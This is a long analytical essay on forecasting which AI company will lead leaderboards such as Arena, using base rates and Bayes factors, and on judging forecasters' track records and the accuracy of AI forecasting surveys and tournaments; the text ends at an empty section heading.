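FutureSearch's published reasons can't justify a factor of 27 by themselves. It pointed to Anthropic's talent and to Claude Code, but members of the crowd could also read about Claude Code, and their 13% already reflects their view of it. Adding it again would count it twice, so only evidence that the crowd lacked or underrated should move the estimate away from 13%.

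Three independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 3 together multiply them by 27. Suppose the evidence is praise from programmers, fast revenue growth and engineers leaving rivals for Anthropic. All three could result from Claude Code's success, in which case the second and third add little to the first. If together they multiply the odds by only 4, Anthropic's probability rises from 13% to 37%.

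A single piece of evidence worth 27 would have to be something like blind comparisons in which an unreleased Anthropic model clearly beat the unreleased models of Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of them due by the autumn. Probably nobody had that in January. The two Google models that held the top places in November came out on about 1 October and on 29 October, and even someone with full access to Anthropic's offices would have known little about them.

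### A base rate from the leaderboard's history

The crowd's 13% is itself a judgement, and one can check it against a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Calculating a base rate for changes of leader requires first deciding what counts as a change. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed OpenAI's GPT-4 on Arena. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* shows Claude 3 Opus with 1253 points and two versions of GPT-4 with 1251 and 1248, all three ranked first. The leader had changed by score, although OpenAI was still joint first by rank. Counting by score avoids this ambiguity but treats a two-point gap as a change.

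Versions of GPT-4 led from about 10 May 2023 until that change, according to a news report carried by Ben's Bites, so OpenAI held first place for ten and a half months. Google was first in November 2025, when the Good Judgment Open question opened, and again at the end of December. Anthropic was ahead by March 2026 and still held the top two places on 8 April, as MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) shows. Anthropic also led in September, before Google overtook it. The leading company therefore changed at least twice between the start of January and the middle of November 2026, and possibly more often, since readings weeks apart can miss a short lead.

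On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead has passed from one model to another much more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes since February 2024 and a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 has held the lead longest since GPT-4, for just over three months.

To turn these histories into probabilities, suppose that changes arrive at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a month. The chance of no change in $t$ months is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose also that once there has been a change, each of the five companies in FutureSearch's ranking is equally likely to be first on the day. The company that leads now then has a probability of

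$$e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{5}$$

and each rival has only the second term. These are the results for the ten months from mid-January to 13 November, with Google as the leader at the start:

| Comparison class | Rate of change | No change in ten months | Google first on the day | Anthropic first on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies on Arena, May 2023 to March 2024 | one in 10.5 months | 39% | 51% | 12% |
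| Companies on Arena, January to mid-November 2026 | two in 10.5 months | 15% | 32% | 17% |
| Models on Epoch AI's index since February 2024 | half of leaders replaced within seven weeks | 1% | 21% | 20% |

Each of these classes has a flaw. The first contains a single long lead from a time when OpenAI had few serious rivals. The second uses events that nobody could have known about in January. The third counts a change even when a company replaces its own model, as Google did on Arena when Gemini 4 Carbon passed Gemini 4 Argon, so it overstates how often companies lose the lead. Arena's board has also existed for only 42 months, so it covers only four separate ten-month periods.

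Another way to estimate the base rate is to count launches. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records nine models from the five companies joining the text board in September 2026, with at least one from each company. One of the nine, Gemini 4 Argon, took first place from another company. At that pace of launches, one change of leader per nine launches would imply a change every month, several times the rate for the whole year. The estimate is too high because the only reason to pick September is the change at the end of it. Anyone building a base rate should choose the period before looking at what happened in it.

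Depending on the reference class, Google's starting probability ranges from 21% to 51%, but Anthropic's only from 12% to 20%. The crowd's estimates, 41% for Google and 13% for Anthropic, fall within these ranges. Someone who believed in January that Anthropic had an 80% chance therefore needed evidence with a Bayes factor of 16 to 29, depending on the class they started from.

### How the question came out

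Google was first, with 1526 points in IT之家's table for 9–15 November, against 1507 for Anthropic.

The January crowd scored 0.44 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. A forecast that gave each of the six answers an equal chance would have scored 0.83. On the log score, the crowd got 0.89, and the equal-chance forecast would have got 1.79. A forecaster who gave Anthropic 80% and divided the rest among the other answers in the crowd's proportions would have scored 1.46 on the Brier score and 2.36 on the log score.

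The crowd's forecast had been closer a month earlier, when it gave Google 53% and would have scored 0.27 on the Brier scale. Over that month, according to Good Judgment Open, Google's probability fell by 12 points, while OpenAI's rose by 11 and Anthropic's by 5. Moving away from Google was still reasonable, because Anthropic had led in March, April and September.

### Claims that sound too wild

People often respond to forecasts about AI by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed this objection in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and in particular AI that can automate all the human work that advances science and technology. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at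 more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky at first found such claims too wild himself, but he came to think that this reaction usually rests on an unstated comparison class. "My startup is going to be the next Google" sounds absurd because there are perhaps millions of startups and almost none turn into Google. Once the class is explicit, one can ask whether it is the right one and how much evidence would overcome the low probability it implies.

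Karnofsky had the most trouble with the reference class of all centuries. His forecasts imply a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the starting probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is plainly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years, people now alive are among its first members. Taking this into account, he starts from about 1 in 1,000, which he concedes is still roughly a hundred times too low for his conclusion.

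Starting from other reference classes, a forecaster needs far less evidence. One such class is based on how long people have been trying. If the sun has risen on each of $N$ days, the simplest estimate of its chance of rising tomorrow is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. The same rule, applied to the 65 years without success between 1956 and 2021, gives a 19% chance of success in the following 15 years. *Semi-informative Priors*, a report that Karnofsky cites, adapts this reasoning and estimates the chance at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Getting from its 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 7, the same as moving Anthropic from 13% to 50% on the leaderboard. Getting from 8% to 10% takes a factor of only 1.3.

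He also considers economic growth, which has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history. A sudden acceleration looks unlikely judging only by the past two centuries, when the world economy grew by a few per cent a year, but projecting the longer trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. On past hype, he relies on a review which found that exaggerated expectations of human-level AI were concentrated between 1956 and 1973, and that the early 1980s boom was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks.

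These replies vary in strength. The one on growth is weak for near dates. Karnofsky admits that the steady growth of recent times makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, and that the long-run projection deserves little weight as a prediction. Three of the four lines of reasoning also draw on analyses by his own foundation, which he discloses. The argument from centuries is about a different claim. Transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one, so a 1 in 1,000 probability that this century is the most important doesn't apply to the arrival of transformative AI.

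Karnofsky's last argument is that a habit of dismissing anything that sounds wild would mislead people who do live in the most important century. That is true, but the same habit would serve people well in nearly every other century. His argument is persuasive only if the rare mistake is extremely harmful, and even then it is a reason to prepare for an improbable event, not to think the event more probable.

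### Whether strong evidence is rare

Even when a claim starts from very long odds, the evidence to overcome them may be easy to find. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu uses his own name as an example. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, but once he introduces himself, a stranger would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence has that name on it. His introduction moves the odds from about 1 to a million to 20 to 1 in favour, which is a Bayes factor of 20 million.

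In replies to the essay, Marcello Herreshoff and Satvik Beri each identified a limit to its argument. Herreshoff pointed out that making an improbable idea plausible is much easier than making a plausible one nearly certain. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting a licence could not make anyone more than 99.9% confident of the holder's identity. Beri warned about adding up small pieces of evidence that are correlated, and noted that hedge funds' results over five years are almost useless for predicting their results the following year.

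A third limit is the speaker's motive. Xu's introduction is strong evidence because hardly anyone with a different name would introduce themselves as Mark Xu. When the head of an AI company says that its next model will be the best in the world, the Bayes factor is close to 1, because company heads say this whether or not it is true.

*Weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, adds that one observation can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Arena's table for 8 April settled who was first that day, but it was much weaker evidence about who would be first on 13 November. At the 2026 rate of change, seeing Anthropic in first place in April would have justified a probability of about 40% that it would be first on 13 November, which is a Bayes factor of 4.5 on the January crowd's 13%. By 29 September, with six and a half weeks to go, the same calculation gives 80%,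 although Google took the lead within two days. That 80% is a Bayes factor of 27 on the January figure, which no argument could have supplied in January but anyone could now get by checking a public web page.

### Whether the burden lies on whoever predicts change

Who has to prove their case depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, though many people assume it is always the person who predicts change. At the rate seen on Arena in 2026, the leading company keeps its place for a given week about 96% of the time, so somebody who predicts a new leader by next Friday needs a good reason. By the Epoch AI figures, a leading model has about a 1% chance of staying first for ten months, so somebody who predicts that it will needs very strong evidence.

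The opposite position is that "nothing will change" is a forecast and needs evidence like any other. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dissent, in which one person has a thesis and the other merely doubts it, from a dispute, in which each has a thesis to prove. Somebody who tells FutureSearch "you haven't convinced me" is in a dissent and has nothing to prove, but somebody who says "Google will still be first" has entered a dispute. In January, moving from the crowd's 41% for Google to 95% required a Bayes factor of 27, the same as moving from the crowd's probability for Anthropic to 80%.

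The second position is better. Under it, anyone whose probability is above or below the base rate has to give evidence for the difference. A doubter who won't give a number avoids this burden but offers nothing anyone can use. In January, an unbiased doubter would have had to say something like 13%, which is itself a forecast.

"No change" also needs as careful a definition as any other forecast. Google was first when the question opened and first when it closed, so a forecaster who named the current leader was right, but one who said that Google would stay first throughout was wrong by March. Forecasters use simple rules of this kind as baselines because they are hard to beat in many fields. These rules still need evidence, as other forecasts do, and their past success provides it.

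### Believing and acting

Someone who only wants an accurate belief can give Anthropic a 37% chance without deciding what probability would be high enough. They need such a threshold when they have to act, and it differs from person to person.

A software company might have to choose in January between a long contract with Anthropic and one with Google, and care only about which company leads Arena in November. If wrongly choosing Anthropic would cost it $3 million and wrongly choosing Google would cost $1 million, it should choose Anthropic only if the probability that Anthropic will lead is above 75%. Evidence would need a Bayes factor of 20 to raise that probability from 13% to 75%. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 25% and the required Bayes factor 2.2. Two companies with different costs can therefore agree on the facts and probabilities and still choose different suppliers.

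Some actions are worth taking without further evidence. Suppose the company could instead spend $50,000 to make its software work with either supplier's models, which would save it $500,000 if Anthropic came first. At a 13% probability, the expected saving is $65,000, so the company should spend the money even though it believes Anthropic probably won't lead. Karnofsky reasons similarly when he declines, "given the stakes", to ignore claims that lack expert consensus.

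It is a mistake to let the stakes change the stated probability. An adviser who believes 13% but reports 50% to make a client take the possibility seriously worsens their expected Brier score by $(0.5-0.13)^2 = 0.14$. The client may also weigh the stakes when deciding how to act on the inflated figure, which would count them twice.

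## Reading a forecaster's track record

FutureSearch's published reasons can't carry Anthropic from 13% to 80%, but a reader might believe the pick anyway because FutureSearch has been right before. Whether that is sensible depends on its track record, meaning the complete set of its earlier forecasts with their outcomes. Seven questions help in judging such a record, and the order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless:

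1. Is the list of forecasts complete?
2. Did the forecaster date each forecast and fix its wording before anyone knew the outcome?
3. Who graded the forecasts?
4. How hard were the questions?
5. What would a simple baseline have scored on the same questions?
6. How many independent forecasts does the list contain?
7. Do they resemble the new claim?

### The list, the dates and the grader

Someone who guesses at random ten times which of five companies will lead can expect to be right twice. If they later mention only those two guesses, they appear never to have been wrong. A reader therefore needs to know how many forecasts there were, including any that were dropped. For example, Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, a report on a contest between AI forecasters and human professionals, states that the organisers asked 327 questions, annulled 30 and scored the other 297. FutureSearch's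 January article gives no such count.

Dates matter because forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that forecasts in a world politics tournament improved steadily over the last twelve weeks of a question. Someone who predicted on 10 November that Google would lead Arena three days later had a much easier task than someone who predicted it in January. The version to score is the one that was public when the reader would have had to act, so a web page that its owner can edit is poor evidence without an archived copy.

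*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two ways that forecasters who grade themselves avoid a miss. They argue that the predicted event almost happened, or that it will still happen later. Such arguments can greatly change a short record. If five of ten forecasts clearly came true and another three are arguable, a strict grader reports 50% and a generous one 80%. FutureSearch graded its own estimates of ChatGPT's subscribers fairly strictly, but an outsider using criteria written in advance would still be a better grader.

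### Difficulty, baselines and hit rates

Forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proposes that tournaments make everybody answer every question, or treat anyone who skips a question as having agreed with the crowd's median. Nobody can impose either rule on a commentator, but a reader can look up what other people expected at the time. Eight correct forecasts about when new models would appear are much less impressive if the companies had already announced six of the dates.

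A forecaster's track record can be compared with a baseline. The easiest baseline to beat is always answering 50%. Always giving the base rate is harder to beat, and copying the price in a betting market is harder still. *The copier line* applies the market baseline to ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill in which forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of 527 entries, 437 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. Chance would explain only about two of these results.

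Many records consist only of a hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. The yearly list in the State of AI Report, for example, comes without probabilities. A hit rate alone can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because there are no stated probabilities to compare it with. If two people each get eight out of ten predictions right, their records look identical. But if the first gave every prediction an 80% chance, the result is what a calibrated forecaster would expect. If the second said 99% every time, a calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer right only about once in 230 sets of ten. A reader who needs 90% certainty before acting would have acted on the second person's forecasts and not on the first's. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

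### How many forecasts are enough

Eight out of ten sounds like skill, but a forecaster who is right only 60% of the time does at least that well about one time in six. Longer records with the same hit rate are much more informative:

| Record | Chance that a forecaster who is right 60% of the time does this well or better | Bayes factor for being right 80% of the time rather than 60% |
|---|---|---|
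| 8 of 10 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 16 of 20 | 5% | 6.2 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.2% | 97 |

Probabilities contain more information than hits and misses, but telling good forecasters apart still takes a long record. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always ten percentage points off. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the error worsens the Brier score by 0.01 on average, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by 0.1. The worse forecaster beats the perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400.

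For two real forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, MacKay shows that over $N$ questions luck moves the gap between their average Brier scores by a standard deviation of at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If two forecasters typically differ by ten points over 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between their average scores is 0.01, so a reader should look for a gap of more than 0.02 before calling either one better. MacKay won a departmental World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 and concludes that luck probably decided it. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) estimates that, even with exactly correct probabilities, the winner of another such contest would have needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups, to have a 95% chance of winning.

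A record too short to tell two good forecasters apart can still be useful. Himmelstein and Atanasov's team tested forecasters' intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, then checked what best predicted their later accuracy. After 20 questions had been settled, the forecasters' activity and results in the tournament predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. At first, the most useful tournament measure was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated them. Past accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions.

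Few people have made 40 forecasts about which AI company will lead, and many are known for one. Suppose a skilled forecaster picks the right company out of five 60% of the time and a guesser 20% of the time. One correct pick then has a Bayes factor of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ in favour of skill. A reader who thought one commentator in ten was skilled should raise the probability that this one is from 10% to 25%. A wrong pick has a Bayes factor of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. If the standings of late November last until the end of the year, FutureSearch's pick will be right on the Artificial Analysis index and wrong on Arena's text board. The odds that FutureSearch is skilled would then be six times higher judged by the index than by the text board.

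Guessing is also a rather weak baseline. Someone with no insight can name the company that leads today, and the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave that strategy a 41% chance in January. Compared with that strategy, one correct pick has a Bayes factor of only about 1.5.

### Forecasters who are known because they were right

If 32 people each guess five coin tosses, on average one gets all five right, since $32 \times (1/2)^5 = 1$. If a reader had chosen that person beforehand, the five correct guesses would have had a Bayes factor of 32 in favour of perfect foresight over guessing. But if the reader hears only about whoever succeeded, the evidence is only that somebody succeeded. That has a 64% chance of happening when all 32 are guessing, so the Bayes factor is at most 1.6.

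If people guess at random which of five companies will win, about a fifth of them will be right. If 125 people do this three years running, on average one will be right every time, and the press will interview that person. A reader who discovers a forecaster through a success should therefore count only the forecasts that come after it. This applies to anyone who first heard of FutureSearch because Anthropic did well in 2026.

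Large tournaments have the same problem. Aldous simulated one with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same, nearly correct probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. A few of the many weaker forecasters beat them because their errors happened to be in the direction of what actually occurred. This result depends on the field including some almost perfect forecasters. The simulation also assumes that people's errors are independent, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters tend to err in the same direction because they judge the same evidence.

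Retesting the top forecasters is the best way to find out whether they were lucky. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament funded by the American intelligence agencies, did this with thousands of volunteers. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, and at the end the project named the top 2% superforecasters. If the ranking had been pure luck, only about 2% of them would have reached the top 2% again. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), about 70% kept their status the following year, and the correlation in accuracy from one year to the next was 0.65. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes some slippage towards the average.

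Luck can't explain a figure like 70%, but individual skill may not fully explain it. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* explains that the project put the top performers into elite teams, where working with other good forecasters probably helped them stay at the top. Other comparisons give lower figures. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' ranks in successive seasons of the same project, and only 0.25 and 0.18 for people who traded in its prediction markets.

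### Forecasts that succeed or fail together

All these calculations treat the forecasts in a record as independent. Suppose instead that the results of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. As evidence about the forecaster's hit rate, $n$ such forecasts are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty forecasts are worth 4.6, and no number of them is ever worth more than five. A record of 40 out of 50 then proves about as much as four out of five, which a forecaster who is right 60% of the time equals or beats a third of the time.

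Forecasts about AI companies are especially likely to come true together, since a good year for one product, such as Claude Code, can fulfill forecasts of revenue, valuation and leaderboard places. A reader can roughly correct for this by grouping the forecasts by what would make them fail, then counting the groups. Repeated updates on one question belong in a single group.

### The dispute over Metaculus's 64 questions

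Two analyses in 2023 reached opposite conclusions about how well the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted AI questions. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, reported that the site's Community Prediction, a median of its users' forecasts, had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Grilo called the AI forecasts "close to random" because always answering 50% scores 0.25. They were slightly worse than always answering 36.5%, Grilo's estimate of how often the answer was yes, which would have scored 0.232. Grilo noted that other categories also contained AI questions. Metaculus also publishes a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, and it scored a much better 0.168 in the same category.

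Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred replied that this category was too small a sample. Metaculus combined it with three related ones, for a total of 64 settled yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on these questions, which the staff members compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.33 for random probabilities.

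The reply also included a simulation in which the staff treated the crowd's average probability on each question as the true one, drew the 64 outcomes at random many times, and scored the crowd each time. The crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, even though its probabilities were right by construction. The real score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration.

Metaculus then argued that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance. This doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be calibrated without doing better than chance, and Metaculus says in the same reply that a calibrated forecaster could score near 0.25. Grilo's complaint was mainly about discrimination, which the simulation doesn't test.

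A different calculation gives Metaculus more support. Suppose the 64 events had been coin tosses and the crowd's forecasts had typically been 20 percentage points away from 50%. The crowd's expected score would then have been $0.25 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$, with a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{64} = 0.025$. Its actual score was more than three standard deviations better, so luck alone is a poor explanation if the questions were independent. An average correlation of 0.05 between them would make the 64 questions equivalent to about 15 independent ones and reduce the gap to 1.6 standard deviations.

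The base rate is a harder test. If the answer was yes about as often in the wider set as in Grilo's category, a constant 36.5% would again have scored about 0.232, and the crowd beat that by 0.025. If the crowd's forecasts typically differed from 36.5% by 20 points, one standard deviation by MacKay's formula is also up to 0.025. The crowd may have known much more than the base rate, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd, because nobody knew the base rate until the questions were settled.

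Metaculus had stronger evidence from 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date. On a measure roughly comparable with the Brier score, the crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand, though hardly anyone who knows the subject would consider all values equally likely.

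Grilo showed that Metaculus's good overall record did not extend to the questions labelled "artificial intelligence". In its reply, Metaculus showed that its crowd did better on a broader set of questions than someone who always says 50%. Metaculus was assessing its own record, and a commenter on the reply pointed out this conflict of interest and asked for the data and analysis. The staff answered that the data were available through the site's public interface and offered to share the code.

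### When a record carries over

Metaculus concedes in its reply that a good record across all its AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Those questions included funding, export bans and computer hardware, and being right about export bans may have little to do with being right about which model comes first.

Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert judgement, whose results Atanasov and Himmelstein tabulate, gives some evidence of how well forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. The correlation between experts' calibration on short-term and long-term forecasts was 0.53, and between their calibration inside and outside their own speciality it was 0.39. For discrimination, the figures were 0.44 and 0.31. If skill follows a bell curve, an expert who is better calibrated than 84% of colleagues in their own field can expect to beat only about 65%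 of them outside it. Part of every track record is also luck, which doesn't carry over to new forecasts.

In the Metaculus data, accuracy can also depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast is. In Grilo's AI category, the Community Prediction scored 0.198 when questions were settled, 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before, which is worse than always saying 50%. Only 13 questions had been open for a full year, so the last figure is uncertain. On those 13, the forecast that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.107, so a long horizon didn't hurt every method. The crowd was also weak on numerical questions about AI. In a tournament on AI progress held on the site, Open Philanthropy found an average log score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions (higher is better for this score).

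Grilo advises looking up a forecaster's record for the same category, type of question and time before the outcome. For FutureSearch's pick, that would mean forecasts made about a year ahead of which company would have the best AI. Arena's leaderboard is so new that it has settled only three such year-end questions, so nobody can have a long record on them. Readers have to use less similar forecasts and give them less weight. Forecasts of who would lead in three months are probably the nearest substitute, followed by forecasts of the same companies' revenue a year ahead. FutureSearch's estimates of ChatGPT's subscribers are a weaker substitute, because someone can be very good at estimating existing numbers without knowing whose model will be best in a year.

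## How surveys, tournaments, expert panels and betting markets have done on AI

Since 2019 several organisations have asked large groups of people to forecast AI progress and later compared the forecasts with what happened. Some groups were made up of superforecasters, some of AI researchers, and some were open to anyone. Hardly any of the questions were about which company would lead, but the results show which kinds of claim about AI people usually get wrong, and in which direction.

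### Errors that cancelled out

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

To look for bias, Prieto checked where each outcome fell within the range that the crowd had thought possible. An outcome counts as 0.3 if the crowd gave a 30% chance to that value or a lower one. Over many questions, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the crowd is unbiased, and bunch near 1 if it expected too little progress. The numbers for all 69 questions spread evenly, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly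 overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though chance could explain that error.

Prieto had doubts about reading this as evidence that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions used a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do not train AI. Counts of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the pattern may not hold for the years since.

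On about 70% of the questions, the crowd did better than a forecast that treated every permitted value as equally likely, which is a low bar. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than forecasts less than a year ahead. The number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question, made no difference either. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far off. Outcomes fell below its tenth percentile more often than between its tenth and fiftieth. With a calibrated crowd, they would fall between the tenth and fiftieth percentiles four times as often as below the tenth.

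### What 169 people expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP surveys, held a tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022. According to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and subject experts, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

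Four of these were about tests of AI. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

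| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor favouring the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But all four are explained by language models generally improving faster than expected, so they are closer to a single event with a typical factor of 2.8.

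The experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect quick progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI, rather than because they knew more about it. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected \$4.50, but it cost \$7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32, but the outcome was 0.01. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

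Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster beat the rules "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", which require no expertise. The Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical participant by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

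The organisers also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve the most trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with the risks they expected by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasts about the next three years were therefore no reason to trust one participant's view of the rest of the century over another's.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, asked its followers what would happen in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents between 30 November and 20 January, who could skip questions. As a group, they expected AI to progress quickly. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human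 extinction.

Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The starting values below include the scores of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
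| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. The median of the FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall median. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it believed the outcome was 66.3%, but later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, which raised the error from six percentage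 points to nearly thirteen.

Unlike the 2022 participants, these respondents easily beat the no-change rule. Their median was closer to the outcome than the starting value was on six of the seven questions. The exception was public concern, where they expected 2% and assuming no change would have been off by less than 0.2 percentage points. The no-change rule is hard to beat on opinion polls but easy to beat on AI benchmarks, so a forecaster's record against it depends heavily on the mix of questions.

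The worst miss was revenue. The outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Tripling even the correct starting figure of \$6.4 billion gives only \$19.2 billion. Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024), where 13 people forecast the same sum and could update until the end of the year, shows a late estimate of \$29.8 billion. Most of the growth was public knowledge by then, so that estimate is not evidence that anyone foresaw it.

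Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy. On weapons, many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. They missed that a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

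More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they considered 80% likely to contain the outcome. The share of ranges that contained it was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. The roughly 900 ranges amount to only seven tests of calibration, because everybody forecast the same seven outcomes.

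The best individual forecasters also got revenue wrong. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, forecast \$17 billion in revenue and was too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra noted that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. The AI Futures Project's staff also did well. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Jonas Vollmer 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though it covers only staff who agreed to share their names. Each of the three did worst on a benchmark where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

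Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly higher on the survey's benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner. The difference was well within what chance could produce, so the survey doesn't show which group forecasts better.

### The expert panel and the events of 2026

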